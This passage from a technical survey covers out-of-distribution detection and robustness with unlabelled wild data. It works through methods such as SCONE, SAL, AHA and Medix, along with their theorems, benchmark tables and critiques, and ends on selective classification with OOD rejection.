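If η < −log 2 − Lδ/2, every shifted input then gets the right class, and the detector accepts it.

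The proof uses two facts. An energy below the margin η implies that |f| > −2η − 2 log 2, and a shifted input's f differs from that of its ID neighbour by less than Lδ. With L = 2 and δ = 3, η has to be below about −3.69 to guarantee that both inputs get the same label. At η = −4, an ID car has f above 6.61, so a nearby snowy car has f above 0.61 and is still classified as a car. At η = −2, the ID car's f may be only 2.62, so the snowy car's could be as low as −3.38, and the classifier would label it a truck.

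In this setting, the result is informative only about classification, not detection. Since exp(f/2) + exp(−f/2) is always at least 2, the energy is never above −log 2, or about −0.69. A detector with its threshold at zero therefore accepts every input, including every deer.

The closeness assumption fails when the shift is severe, such as when fog almost hides a car. It also doesn't separate shifted inputs from unknown ones, because the bound depends only on distance. A deer within δ of a labelled car gets the same guaranteed "car" label as a snowy car at that distance. Bai and colleagues support the assumption with a two-dimensional map of the trained features, in which noisy images lie near clean ones, but they give no value for δ.

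A network can meet a lower, stricter margin by multiplying all its class scores by ten, but this also multiplies the Lipschitz constant L by ten, so the snowy car is no safer than before. Lowering the margin helps only if something, such as a penalty on large weights, keeps L from growing proportionally.

### Results on noisy photographs

For the main experiments, Bai and colleagues used half of the CIFAR-10 training images as labelled data and the other half as the ID part of the wild data. The covariate-shifted images were CIFAR-10 pictures with random (Gaussian) noise. The shares were π_c = 0.5 and π_s = 0.1. (The caption of the paper's main table swaps them.) The researchers trained a separate network for each collection of unknown images and tested it on the same type of noise and the same collection. Each cell gives accuracy on noisy images, then FPR95:

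| Unknown images | Ordinary training, energy score | WOODS | SCONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 75.1% / 35.6% | 52.8% / 2.1% | 84.7% / 10.9% |
| LSUN, cropped | 75.1% / 8.3% | 76.9% / 1.8% | 84.6% / 10.2% |
| LSUN, resized | 75.1% / 27.6% | 78.8% / 0.6% | 80.3% / 0.9% |
| Textures | 75.1% / 52.8% | 83.1% / 39.1% | 85.6% / 37.2% |
| Places | 75.1% / 40.1% | 54.6% / 30.5% | 85.2% / 37.6% |
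| Average | 75.1% / 32.9% | 69.2% / 14.8% | 84.1% / 19.3% |

Bai and colleagues emphasise the result on house numbers, where SCONE reached 84.69% and WOODS 52.76%. This gain of 31.9 points is the largest of the five, which average 14.8. Ordinary training reached 75.05%, so 22.3 points of the gain only recover accuracy that WOODS lost. Mixup, which trains on blends of labelled images and uses no wild data, reached 79.17%. SCONE's average advantage over Mixup is about 5 points.

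SCONE's better classification came with worse detection. Its FPR95 on house numbers was five times that of WOODS, although its average FPR95 was still far below the energy score's after ordinary training. On textures, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 15.0% without any wild data, less than half SCONE's.

The benefit also depended on the type of corruption. Bai and colleagues repeated the house-number experiment with 19 types, and accuracy averaged 81.7% for WOODS and 90.3% for SCONE. The gains were large for several kinds of noise and for frosted-glass blur, where accuracy rose from 38.2% to 69.3%. Fog, brightness and contrast hardly affected WOODS, so SCONE gained almost nothing there. On snow, accuracy rose from 88.1% to 90.9%, but FPR95 also rose, from 2.4% to 13.2%. SCONE did worse overall on defocus blur, where accuracy rose by only 0.1 points and FPR95 rose from 0.9% to 11.2%.

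On larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy on noisy images rose from 44.5% to 65.3%, and FPR95 on plant pictures also rose, from 10.5% to 27.1%. All of these corruptions are computer-generated. On PACS, a dataset with the same kinds of object in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, SCONE averaged 86.4% accuracy across styles, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training.

### Choosing the margin

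An operator with only a wild sample cannot measure accuracy on shifted inputs, because the sample has no labels. Bai and colleagues instead looked at the share of a held-back wild sample that the detector rejected, and chose the margin at which this share suddenly dropped. These are the figures for house numbers:

| Margin η | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 | Rejected share of wild data |
|---|---|---|---|
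| 0 (WOODS) | 52.8% | 2.1% | 58.5% |
| −2 | 58.5% | 3.2% | 55.5% |
| −10 | 84.7% | 10.9% | 17.3% |
| −20 | 84.6% | 19.0% | 16.2% |

The rule picks −10, the best of the eight values tested. A value with fewer misses may lie between −2 and −10, where none were tested. The rule also depends on shifted inputs being much more common than unknown ones, as they were here. In a sample with few shifted inputs, a sudden drop could mean that the detector had started to accept house numbers.

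The rejected share also makes it possible to estimate how many noisy images each detector rejects, which the three reported measures don't cover. Accuracy on shifted inputs counts the classifier's labels whether or not the detector accepts the input, and FPR95 counts only unknown inputs. If 5% of clean images were false alarms and the miss rates matched those in the table, the WOODS detector rejected about 93% of the noisy images and the SCONE detector about 13%. This estimate supports SCONE better than the accuracy figures do, although 13% is still well above the 5% assumed for clean images.

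### The push on shifted inputs remains

SCONE still minimises the share of all wild inputs that it accepts, so rejecting snowy cars improves its objective. Only the margin counteracts this, and only indirectly, through the similarity between snowy cars and labelled ones.

The sigmoid adds to the margin's effect. For a slope of 1, its gradient is about 0.1 for a wild input with an energy of −2, but less than 0.0001 for one with an energy of −10. Once the labelled cars have lowered a snowy car's energy to −10, training does little to raise it again. The same applies to any unknown input whose energy the labelled data lower, which would explain why misses increased with the margin.

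The similarity argument does not account for the whole result, however. Bai and colleagues varied the share of noisy images in the wild data while keeping 10% house numbers, and list a margin of −10 for these runs:

| π_c | Accuracy on noisy images, WOODS | Accuracy on noisy images, SCONE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| 0.1 | 73.7% | 78.3% |
| 0.5 | 52.8% | 84.7% |
| 0.9 | 52.8% | 86.2% |

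The margin did not help when the wild data contained no noisy images, and its benefit grew with the number of noisy images. Proposition 3.1 does not involve wild data, so it implies that the margin should help just as much without noisy images. SCONE must be learning something from these images, even though they are unlabelled and the objective treats them as candidates for rejection. One possible cause is batch normalisation, which rescales the network's features using the averages of the training batch and would adapt to noise when the batch contains it. Bai and colleagues did not test this.

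A theorem that Qingyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2024 describes the conflict more generally. Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Temp-SCONE*, restate it as a lower bound:

error on shifted inputs ≥ C + H − (1/2κ) · [d(P_cov, P_sem) + average over unknown inputs of √((ℓ − log K)/2)]

Here ℓ is the Outlier Exposure loss on an unknown input, whose minimum is log K for K classes. H is the uncertainty about the right labels, C and κ are constants, and d measures how differently networks of the given design can treat shifted and unknown inputs. Training for detection lowers ℓ towards log K, which shrinks the bracketed term and raises the lower bound on the error unless d is large. For example, if a network gives deer a flat prediction and cannot distinguish them from snowy cars, it must give snowy cars a flat prediction too. The theorem covers detectors that use the maximum softmax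 probability, so it applies to SCONE's energy score only by analogy.

### Links between similar images

Wang and Li (2024), in *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization*, dropped the objective of rejecting as much wild data as possible. They describe the data as a graph in which every node is an altered copy of an image, for example a cropped or recoloured one. A link between two copies is strong if they are likely to come from the same image, and labelled images of the same class get additional links. Training then looks for features F that reproduce the matrix of link strengths Ã, scaled for the total links of each node:

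minimise ‖Ã − FFᵀ‖²

The full matrix is too large to handle, so a neural network is trained to minimise an equivalent loss that pulls the features of linked copies together and pushes those of randomly drawn pairs apart. Snowy cars should then end up near sunny ones if enough links connect them, while deer should end up elsewhere.

Wang and Li work out when this succeeds in an example with five nodes. The labelled images are sketches of an angel and a tiger, the shifted images are paintings of the same two subjects, and the unknown image shows a panda. Let α be the chance that altering an image produces an image of the same class in the other style, and β the chance that it produces an image of the other class in the same style. (This α is unrelated to the false alarm rate.) With the weights they chose for the two kinds of link, a classifier trained on the sketches labels both paintings correctly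 if 9α/8 > β. For example, when β = 0.10, it succeeds at α = 0.09 but fails at α = 0.08.

In the failing case, the features record only the style. The two paintings get identical features, and so do the two sketches, so the classifier cannot separate its labelled classes. To avoid this, the alterations must be chosen so that the chance of changing only the style is more than about 89% of the chance of changing only the class. The panda in the example is easy to detect because it shares neither class nor style with the other images. A sketch of a panda would have stronger links to the labelled sketches.

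On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Wang and Li's method lowered average FPR95 by 8.3 points compared with SCONE. On textures, FPR95 fell from 37.2% to 12.1%, but accuracy on noisy images also fell, from 85.6% to 81.4%. Accuracy on clean images was one to two points lower than SCONE's on the three collections detailed in the main table. Wang and Li trained from scratch for 1,000 passes, while SCONE started from a pretrained network and trained for 100. They also detected unknown images by their distance to the nearest labelled features instead of their energy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the graph.

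### A few hundred human labels

A person can tell a snowy car from a deer at a glance. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2025) therefore trains both the classifier and the detector on human labels for a small, selected part of the wild data. *AHA* (Bai, Zhang and Nowak, 2024) gives a rule for choosing which inputs to label.

AHA (Adaptive Human-Assisted OOD learning) uses a detector's score for each wild input to choose which inputs people should label. It looks for the score at which shifted and unknown inputs are equally common, and selects inputs near it. The detector is least able to separate the two groups there, so human labels correct it most often. Labelling the most suspicious inputs would help less, because most of them are unknown inputs that the detector already identifies correctly.

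Finding this score also takes labels. AHA uses a noisy binary search, in which people label inputs near a trial score and the search moves up if most are shifted, or down if most are unknown. A single answer is unreliable because both kinds occur near any trial score. If 60% of the inputs there are shifted, a sample of ten will still contain mostly unknown inputs 17% of the time, and a sample of a hundred about 2% of the time. The search therefore keeps a range of plausible values instead of halving the range after each answer. AHA divides the remaining labels equally between the two sides of the score it finds.

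With a few hundred labels, AHA lowered the average FPR95 on the CIFAR-10 benchmark from SCONE's 19.3% to 3.5%. Accuracy on noisy images rose from 84.1% to 90.0%. Bai, Zhang and Nowak report a gain of 5.05 points instead of 5.9, because the SCONE average in their table does not match its five entries. Unlike SCONE, AHA improved both classification and detection on all five collections. The comparison measures the combined effect of the labels and the selection rule, since SCONE had no labels for wild data. The labels also go out of date with the rest of the sample, so operators would need new ones when conditions change.

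### Conditions that change over time

SCONE learns from one wild sample, but wild data changes over time as the seasons change and new car models appear. Temp-SCONE trains on a sequence of samples from successive periods and adds a penalty for sudden changes in the classifier's confidence. One version measures confidence by the share of inputs whose top probability falls below a fixed level. If this share jumps from 10% in one period to 25% in the next, the drift is 15 points, and a larger drift brings a larger penalty. The other version uses average confidence.

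The method needs more information than SCONE. It uses labelled ID data from every period and calculates the penalty separately on covariate-shifted inputs, so an operator with an unlabelled mixture would first have to pick those inputs out. The training algorithm also penalises a rise in confidence on shifted inputs, which is odd because a classifier that gets better at recognising snowy cars should become more confident about them.

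Naiknaware and colleagues tested Temp-SCONE on CLEAR, a collection of photographs from ten periods, and on American school yearbook portraits spanning a century. They report that it classified noisy images more accurately than SCONE on both datasets, but that its detection results were mixed for one of the two networks on CLEAR. They show these results only as plots. When they used four unrelated datasets as the periods, starting with CIFAR-10, the penalty did not consistently improve results. On the second dataset, which has ten classes, every method classified fewer than 10% of clean images correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

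Results on the unrelated datasets can also vary considerably by chance. The penalty is zero in the first period, because there is no earlier period to compare with, so SCONE and both versions of Temp-SCONE train identically. Yet with blurred images as the shifted inputs and house numbers as the unknown ones, their FPR95 in that period was 65.0%, 65.3% and 50.0%. With noisy images, SCONE had an FPR95 of 56.1% and an accuracy of 59.3% on the shifted images, far from the 10.9% and 84.7% that Bai and colleagues had reported for the same datasets.

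## Finding the outliers first, and what can be proved, from 2022

Wild data takes time to gather and goes out of date, so developers would prefer a detector that learns from labelled data alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that no algorithm can learn such a detector in general, and identified special cases in which one can. In 2024 a group that included Fang and Li proposed SAL (Separate And Learn), which picks likely unknown inputs out of a wild sample and then trains a detector on them.

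### What labelled data alone can teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the 2022 results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's performance approaches that of the best available detector as the labelled sample grows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair of known and unknown distributions under consideration. The algorithm trains only on ID inputs and has no information about how common unknown inputs will be in deployment.

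Detection is not learnable if known and unknown inputs can overlap. Suppose a fifth of the known pictures and a fifth of the unknown ones are too dark to show whether they contain a car or a deer. The detector has to accept or reject all the dark pictures:

| Unknown share in deployment | Error if it accepts dark pictures | Error if it rejects them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% |
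| 90% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% |

The labelled data look the same in both rows, so no algorithm can tell from them which choice is right. Fang and colleagues express this as a necessary condition. For every share π of unknown inputs,

lowest combined error = (1 − π) · lowest error on ID inputs + π · lowest error on unknown inputs

One detector must therefore be best on both kinds of input. In the example, some detector makes no errors on ID inputs and another makes none on unknown inputs, so the right side is zero, but the left side is 2%. AUROC does not depend on π, but overlap can make detection unlearnable under that measure too, because different unknown distributions may overlap different parts of the known data, and the best ranking for one is then not the best for another.

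Even without overlap, a finite sample leaves gaps between the labelled inputs, and the data do not show whether a gap belongs to a known class. Fang and colleagues' theorem on this problem uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available detectors can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is normally enough for learning from labelled examples of every class, and neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. The theorem proves that this is not enough here if the detectors can accept unlimited numbers of different inputs and every input is rejected by at least one detector.

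For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each. That makes about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images, too many for the condition to help in practice.

Fang and colleagues get a more useful result when only finitely many ID distributions are possible, as when developers work with a few fixed datasets. If the input space is also bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a single detector can be nearly optimal on the ID data and on every unknown distribution that might appear alongside them. They conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

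### A gap between known and unknown inputs

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability. In their non-uniform version, the number of labelled inputs needed may depend on the specific distributions, and the algorithm determines when it has enough. They prove that detection can still be unlearnable when known and unknown inputs do not overlap, even with no restriction on the detectors. This disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

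Detection becomes learnable in this weaker sense if every unknown input lies more than some distance r from every known one. The algorithm accepts an input only if no permitted unknown distribution could have produced it, so with a gap of r it accepts every input within r of a labelled one. It never accepts an unknown input, and its false alarms decline as labelled inputs fill the region of the known classes.

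If that region has a limited diameter, a fixed number of labelled inputs is enough for any permitted pair of distributions. But that number can be very large, because covering a ball of diameter 10r in n dimensions takes at least 5ⁿ balls of radius r, or about 10 million for n = 10. The rule would also reject a snowy car that lies further than r from every sunny one, so the distance has to reflect what the picture shows, not just how it looks.

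Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable without a gap if the known and unknown inputs do not overlap and at least one of the two has a density that changes gradually. They suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind.

The impossibility proofs rely on unknown inputs that could be anywhere the labelled data give no information, but a wild sample contains unknown inputs and so shows where they are. This is why the bound that Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2010 holds for any distribution of unknown inputs. For dark pictures that could show either a car or a deer, the detector cannot avoid all errors, but it can find the best compromise at a chosen false alarm rate. The guarantee covers only the kinds of unknown input in the sample, and the impossibility results still apply to any others.

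### How SAL filters a wild sample

WOODS trains on the whole wild sample and relies on its false alarm limit to protect the known inputs. SAL, which Xuefeng Du and colleagues introduced in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, uses loss gradients to remove most of the known inputs from that sample before it trains the detector. The gradient for an input has one number per network weight, which shows how the loss on that input would change if that weight changed.

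1. Train a classifier on the labelled data and average its loss gradients over them. Call this reference gradient ḡ.
2. For each wild input, take the label that the classifier predicts, calculate the gradient of the loss for that label, and subtract ḡ. Call the result gᵢ.
3. Find the direction v, of length 1, that maximises the sum of (v · gᵢ)² over all wild inputs. This is the top singular vector of the matrix of gradients.
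4. Give each wild input the filter score (v · gᵢ)².
5. Set a threshold that, for example, 95% of the labelled inputs stay below. Wild inputs above it become candidate outliers.
6. Add a detection output to the trained classifier, and train it to separate labelled inputs from candidate outliers while continuing to train the classifier on the labelled data.

The idea is that known inputs fit the classifier, so their gradients stay close to ḡ, while unknown inputs fit badly and have larger gradients. In the experiments, Du and colleagues used only gradients from one late layer and ran the third step separately for each predicted class. Using a single direction for all classes worked about as well.

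For an example with two weights, suppose ḡ = (0.1, 0.1) and the wild sample contains three cars and three deer:

| Wild input | Gradient | After subtracting ḡ | Filter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.7) | 0.25 |
| Car 2 | (0.8, 0.0) | (0.7, −0.1) | 0.25 |
| Car 3 | (−0.3, −0.2) | (−0.4, −0.3) | 0.25 |
| Deer 1 | (3.5, 3.9) | (3.4, 3.8) | 25 |
| Deer 2 | (4.7, 2.3) | (4.6, 2.2) | 25 |
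| Deer 3 | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.25 |

The top direction is v = (0.8, 0.6). Deer 1 has a projection of 0.8 × 3.4 + 0.6 × 3.8 = 5 and a score of 5² = 25. If 95% of the labelled cars score below 1, SAL selects Deer 1 and Deer 2 and misses Deer 3.

SAL can miss a deer like this because confident predictions give small gradients, so its filter works worst on the unknown inputs that the classifier labels most confidently. With softmax and the usual loss, the gradient depends on the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. If a car-truck classifier gives a deer a "car" probability of 0.6, the differences are −0.4 and 0.4. At a probability of 0.99 they are −0.01 and 0.01, so with the same features the gradient is 40 times smaller and its square 1,600 times smaller.

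The direction v can also miss unknown inputs when they are rare. Suppose deer have an average squared projection of 25 in one direction, and cars, the known inputs, have an average of 1 in another. If 10% of the wild sample is deer, the deer contribute 2.5 to the sample average in their direction and the cars contribute 0.9 in theirs, so v points towards the deer. If only 1% is deer, the contributions are 0.25 and 0.99, and v follows ordinary variation among the cars.

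### How clean the candidate outliers are

Du and colleagues measured the filter's errors with CIFAR-100 as the known data and textures as the unknown images. The last two columns of the table give the share of known images among the candidates, which follows from the two error rates and π, and the FPR95 of the finished detector:

| π | Known images filtered out | Unknown images missed by the filter | Known share of candidates | FPR95 |
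|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.1% | 37% | 48% | 5.77% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 30% | 32% | 5.73% |
| 0.2 | 4.5% | 22% | 19% | 5.71% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 20% | 6% | 5.64% |

When unknown images are rare, many of the candidates are known images, but the candidate set is still much cleaner than the wild sample. At π = 0.05, filtering reduces the share of known images from 95% to about 48%, and the detector then performs almost as well as at π = 0.5. It can learn what textures look like from the 63% of texture images that the filter found, and the known images among the candidates resemble labelled images, which train the detector to treat such images as known. The researchers did not test π = 0.01, but about 83% of the candidates would be known images at that level even if the filter's error rates stayed the same as at π = 0.05.

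Training a detector on the candidates gave an average FPR95 of 1.9% on five collections, compared with 33.6% when Du and colleagues used the filter score itself to detect unknown images. The filter also matters. Replacing SAL's score with GradNorm, an earlier score that measures the overall size of a gradient, gave an FPR95 of 23.8%. Using random labels instead of predicted ones raised the FPR95 to 57.4%, probably because a wrong label gives known images large gradients too.

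### The theorems on filtering and detection

The theory behind SAL uses three quantities:

- β measures smoothness. If the network's weights move by a distance d, the loss gradient for any input changes by at most β · d.
- R* is the lowest average loss that any network of the given design can achieve on the whole ID distribution.
- ζ is a lower bound on the discrepancy, the distance between the average gradient on ID data and the average gradient on wild data, both calculated with predicted labels. The bound must hold for every network with a sufficiently low ID loss.

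Let T be the filter's threshold and M the largest possible filter score. With probability at least 0.9, Du and colleagues prove that

- share of known wild inputs filtered out ≤ 8βR*/T + sampling error
- share of unknown wild inputs missed ≤ δ + sampling error, where δ = max(0, 1 − Δ/π) / (1 − T/M)

Here Δ = 0.98η²ζ² − 8βR*, and η is a number between 0 and 1 for which (1 − η)²ζ² is greater than 8βR*. A large discrepancy therefore lowers the miss rate, and a high ID loss raises both error rates. The term δ disappears completely if

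ζ ≥ 2.011 · √(8βR*) + 1.011 · √π

A further theorem bounds the finished detector's loss. With probability at least 0.89, the loss exceeds the lowest possible by at most sampling error plus an amount that grows with δ and with (1 − π)R*/(πT). If R* and δ are zero and the samples are large enough, the detector is nearly as good as one trained on correctly labelled unknown inputs. As with WOODS, the guarantee applies to unknown inputs from the same source as those in the wild data.

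### Do deep networks meet the conditions?

Du and colleagues note that networks with smooth activation functions and bounded weights satisfy the smoothness condition. Their experiments use networks with rectified linear units, which have a kink at zero, so these networks do not strictly satisfy the condition. This gap between theory and practice is common and probably not the most serious one here.

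The condition on ID loss is more doubtful. To check the inequality for ζ, the researchers dropped the term with R*, arguing that the loss can be close to zero in very large networks. They report that the measured discrepancy then easily met the condition. At π = 0.5, for example, it was 2.49, and the required value was 0.71. But R* is the loss on the whole distribution, not on the training images, and SAL's CIFAR-100 classifier mislabels 26% of test images. For each mislabelled image, the classifier gives the right class a probability of at most a half, so the loss is at least log 2, or 0.69. The average loss is therefore at least 0.26 × 0.69 ≈ 0.18. If no network of this design could do better and β were 1, the omitted term would be about 2.4, and the required discrepancy would rise from 0.71 to about 3.1, which is more than the measured 2.49. The true values of β and R* are unknown, so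 the condition may still hold, but the calculation shows that the dropped term can determine whether it does.

The condition is also harder to meet when unknown inputs are rare. The wild data are a mixture, so their average gradient differs from the ID average by π times the difference between the unknown and ID averages. Even with R* = 0, the unknown and ID averages must differ by at least 1.011/√π, which is 3.2 at π = 0.1 and 10.1 at π = 0.01.

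The sampling errors are also a problem. They grow with √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n is the number of labelled inputs. A network like the one in the main experiments has about two million weights, and the labelled sample had 25,000 images, so this factor is about 9. Unless the constants are very small, the bounds allow error rates above 100%.

SAL can also work where the theorems do not apply. Suppose that after we subtract ḡ, half the deer have gradients of (4, 3) and the other half have (−4, −3). Their average is zero, so the discrepancy is zero and the theorems give no guarantee. But SAL squares the projections, so all the deer still get a score of 25. The theorems make it plausible that filtering helps, but the case for using SAL on deep networks rests on experiments.

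### Results on CIFAR-100

The main experiments repeat the stationary WOODS test at π = 0.1. SAL's average FPR95 was 1.88%, compared with 7.80% for the best earlier method. Du and colleagues label that method WOODS, but its figures match those of WOODS-alt, the variant with a learned detection score. WOODS with the energy score had an FPR95 of 11.5%.

| Unknown images | WOODS-alt, FPR95 | SAL, FPR95 |
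|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.12% | 0.07% |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.11% | 0.06% |
| LSUN, resized | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| Textures | 9.12% | 5.73% |
| Places | 29.58% | 3.53% |
| Average | 7.80% | 1.88% |

Almost 90% of SAL's average improvement over WOODS-alt comes from the places dataset. WOODS-alt already detected house numbers and both versions of LSUN almost perfectly, so SAL could improve little on those. SAL's classification accuracy was lower, at 73.7% compared with 75.2% for WOODS-alt.

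SAL kept its advantage with different networks. With a ResNet-34, its average FPR95 was 1.6%, compared with 8.3% for the method labelled WOODS, and with the smaller ResNet-18 it was 5.1% against 11.6%. SAL also did better when the unknown images were closer to the known ones. When Du and colleagues used 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes as known and the other 50 as unknown, its FPR95 was 29.7%, compared with 41.3% for WOODS. Near-perfect detection of house numbers is therefore weak evidence that a method can detect unfamiliar classes that resemble the known ones.

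### When SAL meets a different source

Du and colleagues put their non-stationary results in an appendix. They used CIFAR-10 as the known data and mixed it with random web images, again at π = 0.1, then tested on the usual five collections. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC:

| Unknown test images | WOODS | SAL |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 5.70% / 0.985 | 4.94% / 0.975 |
| LSUN, cropped | 1.31% / 0.997 | 2.73% / 0.982 |
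| LSUN, resized | 4.13% / 0.990 | 3.46% / 0.982 |
| Textures | 17.92% / 0.964 | 11.60% / 0.972 |
| Places | 19.14% / 0.957 | 14.76% / 0.963 |
| Average | 9.64% / 0.979 | 7.50% / 0.975 |

The averages are means of the five reported results. SAL's average FPR95 was 0.71% when the source stayed the same, so changing the source raised it about tenfold. SAL still beat WOODS by 2.1 points on average FPR95, so an operator who accepts 95% of known inputs would prefer it. Its average AUROC was slightly lower than that of WOODS, so it was no better overall at ranking known and unknown images.

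SAL's lead was much larger on held-out images from the same web collection, with an FPR95 of 10.2% against 19.8%. Filtering seems to help most with the kinds of unknown input in the wild sample, and only some of the improvement carries over to other kinds.

The appendix has no matching test with CIFAR-100, where a change of source had hurt WOODS far more. The closest experiment uses Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. When Du and colleagues put cropped versions in the wild data and tested on resized ones, SAL's FPR95 was 43.1%. When they swapped the two versions, it was 19.3%. SAL beat two other methods that use unlabelled data, whose best results were 57.5% and 29.5% respectively. Cropping and resizing are only two ways of preparing photographs from one collection, so the 43.1% result suggests that even a modest change can hurt detection when there are many known classes.

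### Medians instead of a top direction

*Medix* keeps SAL's gradients and its final training step but changes how the filter selects outliers. It compares ḡ with the element-wise median of the wild gradients, meaning the median for each weight separately. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers added house numbers to a sample of CIFAR-10 images and found that the distance between the two grew steadily. The filter reverses this process:

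1. Calculate the distance between ḡ and the median of the wild gradients.
2. For each wild input, calculate how much this distance would fall if that input were removed.
3. Remove the k inputs with the largest falls and add them to the candidate outliers.
4. Repeat until no removal reduces the distance by more than a small amount, or until the procedure reaches a maximum number of rounds.

A few extreme gradients can move an average a long way but barely affect a median, so the median is also insensitive to how extreme an outlier is. Suppose five wild inputs have gradients of 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 5.0 for one weight, and the reference is 0.1. The median is 0.3. Removing either the 5.0 or the 0.4 lowers it to 0.2, so the filter scores both inputs the same for this weight. It can distinguish them only by combining many weights, if an unknown input's gradient is on the side of the median away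 from the reference for most of them.

*Medix* includes a bound on the share of known wild inputs that an ideal version of the filter discards. This version knows how many known inputs the sample contains, keeps exactly that many, and finds the best subset instead of removing inputs step by step. If the gradients of known inputs have no heavy tails, then with probability at least 1 − δ (here a chosen failure probability),

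share of known inputs discarded ≤ π/(1 − π) + [2/(1 − π)²] · √(log(2/δ)/(2m))

where m is the size of the wild sample. For π = 0.1, m = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the limit is about 14.5%. However, any filter that discards the right number of inputs satisfies this bound. A sample with 1,000 unknown and 9,000 known inputs would lose 1,000 inputs, and even if all of them were known, that would be only 11.1% of the known ones. The bound therefore does not show that medians choose better than chance. A companion result limits how far the median of the kept gradients can lie from ḡ, which does depend on the selection rule.

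Abbas and colleagues report that the method outperformed all 20 methods they compared it with on eleven pairs of known and unknown datasets. Its average FPR95 was lower than WOODS's by 1.32 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.60 points on CIFAR-10. SAL's leads in its own paper were larger, at 5.92 points over WOODS-alt and 3.06 points over WOODS. The two groups ran their own comparisons, so these leads don't show which filter is better.

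### Wrong labels, clusters and known classes

SAL needs a threshold, and *Medix* needs a stopping rule. LoD (loss-difference OOD detection), from 2025, avoids both by deliberately giving wild inputs wrong labels. If a wild car is labelled "truck", the network's loss on that picture stays high because the label conflicts with the many labelled cars. A deer labelled "truck" conflicts much less with the labelled data, so the network can learn the label. An ordinary clustering algorithm then divides the wild inputs into two groups by their losses. Another method, C-WOE, uses weights for clusters of inputs.

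None of these filters prevents the snowy car from being mistaken for an outlier. If the classifier is unsure about the image, the image's gradient is large, and SAL may select it as an outlier and train the detector to reject it.

Research on semantically coherent detection takes such inputs into account. Jingkang Yang, Haoqi Wang and colleagues proposed this setting in 2021, after noticing that benchmarks counted images of known classes as unknown merely because they came from another dataset. In their setting, if cats are a known class, a picture of a cat is a known input whichever dataset it comes from. Their training method groups labelled and unlabelled images into clusters. If one known class dominates a cluster, the method assigns that class to the cluster's unlabelled images and adds them to the classifier's training data.

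A method of this kind can return a snowy car to the classifier, not just leave it out of the outlier set. It depends on clusters that follow the content of the pictures. If snowy cars and snowy deer form one cluster because of the snow, the method either labels deer as cars or fails to recover the cars. In 2023, Lu and colleagues replaced simple clustering with optimal transport, which assigns all the images to clusters jointly to get the best overall fit.

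### Filtering a language model's answers

HaloScope (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) applies filtering to text from large language models in order to train a classifier that recognises false answers. In use, these models produce an unlabelled mixture of true and false answers, much like wild data.

HaloScope uses the model's internal features for each answer instead of loss gradients. It subtracts the features' average over all answers and finds the directions in which they vary most. It labels answers with large projections onto these directions as candidate falsehoods and the rest as probably true. A small classifier then learns to separate the two groups.

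SAL gets a reference gradient and a threshold from labelled ID data, but HaloScope has no corresponding set of answers known to be true. The directions of greatest variation could also reflect the topic or length of the answers. Developers therefore need some answers that people have checked, to test whether the classifier has learned to recognise falsehood.

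## Deciding what to reject, from 2023

A detector gives each input a score, but the operator still has to decide which inputs to reject. A vehicle classifier will mislabel a deer, because it has no class for deer, but it can also mistake a blurred van for a truck. Sending either picture to a person prevents the mistake, so the rejection rule has to weigh both risks.

### Selective classification

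In selective classification, a classifier labels some inputs and rejects those it would probably get wrong. The theory assumes that every input belongs to a known class. Under that assumption the best rule is Chow's, from 1970, which rejects an input when its chance of error is above a fixed limit. If the class probabilities are accurate, the chance of error is

e(x) = 1 − top softmax probability

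Chow's rule is therefore the same threshold on the maximum softmax probability that Hendrycks and Gimpel later proposed for detecting unknown inputs.

This threshold can fail badly when inputs come from unknown classes. Suppose a picture has a 60% chance of showing a car, 30% of showing a truck and 10% of showing an animal. A classifier trained only on cars and trucks divides the first two figures by their total and gives 67% for car and 33% for truck. It gives the same two probabilities for a picture with a 6% chance of showing a car, 3% of showing a truck and 91% of showing an animal.

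### The rule for both risks

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived the best rule for a classifier that meets both kinds of input. They minimise

c_err · (share of known inputs accepted with a wrong label) + c_in · (share of known inputs rejected) + c_out · (share of unknown inputs accepted)

The three weights add up to 1. Each combines the cost of one mistake with how common that kind of input is in deployment.

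The rule follows from comparing the two options for a single input x. Rejecting it adds c_in · p_in(x) to the total. Accepting it adds c_err · p_in(x) · e(x) + c_out · p_out(x). Dividing both by p_in(x) shows that the operator should reject x if

c_err · e(x) + c_out · g(x) > c_in, where g(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x)

This is Chow's rule when c_out = 0, and when c_err = 0 only the density ratio g matters, as in pure OOD detection. When both are nonzero, a moderate chance of error and a moderate density ratio can together justify a rejection that neither would justify alone.

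SIRC, an earlier method by Xia and Bouganis (2022), also combines a confidence score with a detection score, but it multiplies them, whereas the derivation shows that they should be added.

### The density ratio from wild data

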